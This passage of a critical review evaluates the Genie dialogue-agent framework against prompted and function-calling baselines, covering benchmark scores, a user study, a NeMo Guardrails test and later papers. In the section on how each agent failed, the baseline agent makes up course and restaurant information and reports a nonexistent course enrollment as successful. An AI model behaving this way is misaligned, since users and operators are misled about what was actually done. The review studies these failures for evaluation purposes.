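| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 48.9 | 41.7 | 81.7 |
| Genie with Llama 3.1 70B | 82.1 | 75.9 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 50.8 | 43.8 | 69.8 |
| Genie with GPT-4o-mini | 82.5 | 80.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 55.1 | 42.7 | 82.5 |
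| Genie with GPT-4 Turbo | 82.5 | 83.4 | 92.7 |

With GPT-4 Turbo, Genie beat the best version of AnyTOD by 17.5 points in the bank domain, 20.5 in trip and 6.4 in trivia. Genie raised the scores of all three language models in every domain, although Llama gained only half a point in trivia. The small GPT-4o-mini with Genie also beat GPT-4 Turbo without it in all three domains, so a developer may be able to use a cheaper model if code handles the policy.

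The two AnyTOD rows come closest to isolating the effect of a coded policy, because both use the same underlying model with the same training. The policy added about 12 points on bank, 11 on trip and 5 on trivia, but without the extra training, the policy made no difference on trivia.

The comparison with the prompted models is harder to interpret because they had no worked examples and their bank instructions were vague in places. One instruction was that if the user's details are incomplete, the process "either proceeds or halts". GPT-4 Turbo gained most from Genie in the trip domain, at 40.7 points. But the trip worksheets have only six fields and no predicates, and a policy that small shouldn't overload a prompt. The model may instead have had trouble telling similar actions apart, since the action list has separate labels for a simple direction, a detailed one and the last one.

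Some of the benchmark's answers are also wrong. In one bank conversation, a 93-year-old customer doesn't know the account number, so the wizard asks for a date of birth. The customer answers, "What am I doing here?" Under the policy, the agent should ask for the date again. Genie did, but the wizard moved on to the mother's maiden name, so Genie's response counted as an error. Joshi and colleagues attribute most of Genie's errors to inconsistent labels like this one, though they don't give a count. The same labels must also have lowered the other systems' scores.

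In their lecture, Lam and Joshi criticise such benchmarks as unrealistic, because few users in them change their minds or go off course, and as "too easy for LLMs". The claim that they are too easy is hard to reconcile with GPT-4 Turbo's score of 42.7 on trip, unless the prompt or the labels lowered that score.

### Sixty-two people and three tasks

For the user study, Joshi and colleagues recruited 42 people through Prolific, a site where researchers find paid participants. Of these, 22 had to book a restaurant and 20, who identified as students, had to submit a support ticket. Another 20 people, all university students, had to enroll in two courses.

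Joshi and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to Genie or to the function-calling baseline. The two agents looked identical on screen and both ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The baseline could also use Genie's knowledge parser to turn questions into SUQL queries. This made the comparison fairer, because otherwise Genie might have won simply by having better access to the data.

Joshi and colleagues then read the conversations, about 300 turns for each agent, and scored them on four measures:

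- Semantic parsing accuracy is the share of function calls, database queries and field values that the parser got right. The baseline has no separate parser, so it has no score.
- Execution accuracy is the share of the agent's function calls and queries that were correct.
- Dialogue act accuracy is the share of the acts required under the policy that the agent performed.
- Goal completion rate is the share of conversations in which the user completed the task with the right values.

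The table gives the baseline's score before Genie's, in percent:

| Measure | Restaurant | Ticket | Course | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic parsing accuracy | – / 93.8 | – / 85.8 | – / 94.1 | – / 91.4 |
| Execution accuracy | 50.0 / 88.0 | 58.6 / 80.0 | 79.2 / 89.7 | 65.4 / 86.5 |
| Dialogue act accuracy | 57.7 / 92.5 | 67.6 / 82.5 | 77.8 / 92.9 | 69.1 / 89.2 |
| Goal completion rate | 54.5 / 91.6 | 0.0 / 80.0 | 10.0 / 80.0 | 21.8 / 82.8 |

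Execution accuracy favours the baseline because it covers only the calls an agent makes. An agent's score doesn't drop when it makes up an answer instead of querying the database. Dialogue act accuracy probably favours Genie, since it uses Genie's own list of acts and the scorers had to translate the baseline's free-form replies into that list.

Goal completion matters most to a company, but it is an imperfect measure. The restaurant booking for 87,236 people could count as a success, because it matched the values the user gave. The baseline's zero on tickets may also be a little harsh, because in the conversation that Joshi and colleagues present as the baseline's good example, the participant asked five questions about enrollment and leave, got detailed answers and never asked for a ticket.

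### How each agent failed

The baseline made up information in 7 of 10 course conversations, 4 of 11 ticket conversations and 5 of 10 restaurant conversations. In one course conversation, the agent had access to the university's course database throughout, but when a student asked for programming courses, it suggested generic titles such as "Web Development". When the student asked for the course IDs, it replied that these "can vary by institution". The student eventually chose "Machine Learning" from another generic list, and the agent reported that the enrollment had succeeded, even though the course had no code.

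The baseline also submitted forms too early in all three tasks. One participant asked for the best barbecue restaurant in San Francisco. The baseline collected the date, time and party size, and asked the participant to approve a booking at "Best BBQ in San Francisco". It named the actual restaurant only after making the reservation.

A developer could prevent some of these failures without Genie. The enrollment function could reject any course that isn't in the database, for example, and the booking function could require a restaurant's ID. Joshi and colleagues don't report a baseline with such checks, so the study compares Genie with function calling that does little to validate its inputs. However, these checks wouldn't stop the agent from making up answers to questions.

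The baseline's dialogue act accuracy also fell by about 43% from the start of conversations to the end, while Genie's fell by about 8% and stayed above 80%. Joshi and colleagues take this as evidence that language models lose track of context. That is plausible, but the rules about confirming and submitting apply mostly near the end, so an agent that handles those rules badly would decline even if it kept track of all the context. A fairer test of context tracking would apply the same rule early in some conversations and late in others.

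Genie's parser was least accurate on the ticket task, which had the most worksheets. Incorrect, irrelevant or missing knowledge queries made up 43% of its errors there. Another 21% were wrong function calls, and in 21% the user refused to give a required value and the agent couldn't continue. In the remaining 14%, the parser updated an old worksheet when it should have opened a new one. These percentages would fit a total of 14 errors, so they are only a rough guide to the most common errors. On the other two tasks, all the errors were wrong function calls or mishandled knowledge queries.

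A conversation with Genie lasted about ten turns, and roughly 9% of parser outputs were wrong, so most conversations probably contained at least one parsing error. More than 80% still ended with the task complete, so many of the errors must have been harmless, or users corrected them. This is some evidence that Genie's practice of restating queries and asking for confirmation works, despite the failures in the published transcripts.

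### Groups of about ten

Joshi and colleagues don't state how many people used each agent for each task, and their percentages don't quite fit the number of participants. On the restaurant task, Genie's 91.6% success rate suggests that 11 of 12 people succeeded, and the baseline's 54.5% suggests 6 of 11, but the task had 22 participants, not 23. Genie's overall rate of 82.8% is also slightly below the 83.9% average of its three task rates.

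Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two agents were equally good. The p-values below were calculated for this report, not by Joshi and colleagues. For restaurants, 11 of 12 against 6 of 11 gives a probability (p) of about 0.07, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If each agent had 11 users, with 10 and 6 successes, p would be about 0.15. Joshi and colleagues used a t-test, and the earlier version of their paper doesn't mark the restaurant difference as significant either.

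The evidence is much stronger for the other two tasks. If Genie completed 8 of 10 tickets and the baseline completed none of 10, p is below 0.001. For courses, if Genie completed 8 of 10 and the baseline 1 of 10, p is about 0.006. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain Genie's lead, but eight successes in ten are compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

The course result has also changed. In the July 2024 version of the paper, Genie's completion rate was 50% for courses and 74.2% overall. In later versions, these rates are 80% and 82.8%, with no explanation for the increase, while the baseline's scores are unchanged. If the original 50% meant 5 of 10, the difference from the baseline would not be significant (p is about 0.14). The multi-step query parser that OVAL built for the course agent might account for the increase. But if OVAL collected new conversations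 with an improved Genie and kept the old ones for the baseline, the comparison would no longer be fully randomised.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. Joshi and colleagues say they checked each conversation by hand, but they don't mention a second annotator or say whether the scorers knew which agent they were judging. Hiding the agent's identity would have been hard when scoring Genie's parses, but easier for goal completion, where a scorer could compare the submitted form with the user's requests. The paper also reproduces a participant questionnaire but reports no satisfaction results. These could differ from the goal completion results, since a user might prefer an agent that answers questions at length even if it never submits the ticket.

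The study also can't show which part of Genie made the difference. The baseline lacks Genie's coded policy, dialogue state, example parses and turn-by-turn instructions, and Joshi and colleagues didn't test a version of Genie with one of these removed. A developer who wants only some of the benefit, such as a reliable memory for form values, can't tell from the study how much of the system to adopt.

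Despite these weaknesses, the study is more informative than StarV2 about how Genie would perform in use. The participants wrote freely, changed their minds and sometimes tried to trick the agent, as real customers do. The baseline failed in ways that matter to a business, and Joshi and colleagues published bad conversations from Genie and good ones from the baseline.

### The NeMo Guardrails test

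Joshi and colleagues also tried to build a restaurant agent with NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for constraining a language model with rules. They wrote two programs meant to collect a restaurant, date, time and party size. They sent each program four opening messages, ten times each, using GPT-4 Turbo. They counted a reply as successful if it continued the conversation and asked for at least one missing detail.

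Both programs succeeded every time when the message was "Hey I'd like to book a restaurant". When the message also named a restaurant, one succeeded three times in ten and the other seven times in ten. When it gave the restaurant, time and date, neither ever succeeded. Typically, the agent failed by replying that it couldn't make real-time bookings.

Such replies suggest that the booking procedure never started. One program had a single sample sentence for recognising a booking request. More samples might have helped, and Genie needs example parses too. Genie's own developers wrote both programs, and the test ended after the agent's first reply. The test shows that a simple NeMo program can fail on an ordinary request, but it is weak evidence about what an experienced NeMo developer could build.

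### Newer models and the company pilots

GPT-4 Turbo is now far behind the best models, so the 21.8% completion rate is weak evidence of what a prompted agent could achieve today. *TOD-ProcBench* (Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat newer models on 55 sets of "if-then" instructions for customer service. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found the relevant instruction 83% of the time but got both the instruction and the next action right only 39.5% of the time. However, about 95% of the replies it wrote followed the instructions. Several actions can be reasonable at the same point, which may explain part of the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged its own replies, and in a separate test it distinguished compliant replies from violations with only 76% accuracy.

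Newer papers also offer evidence on explicit memory. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) found that after a user changed a value, the old one could still influence what language models did. Its controller, which corrects a model's database queries without keeping a full dialogue state, raised task success from 27% to 37% across five models, so developers may get some of the benefit from a simpler system than Genie. An explicit state also makes errors easier to detect. *SAGE* (Khoury, Lin and Mishra, 2026) used rules and small models to check changes in the state, and matched or beat GPT-4.1 at spotting errors the researchers had planted in conversations.

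None of these tests includes Genie. Lam and Joshi mention pilots in their 2025 lecture but name no companies and give no results. A pilot could test Genie with customers who need the booking or the ticket, and who may give up sooner than paid participants when the agent asks for the same detail again.
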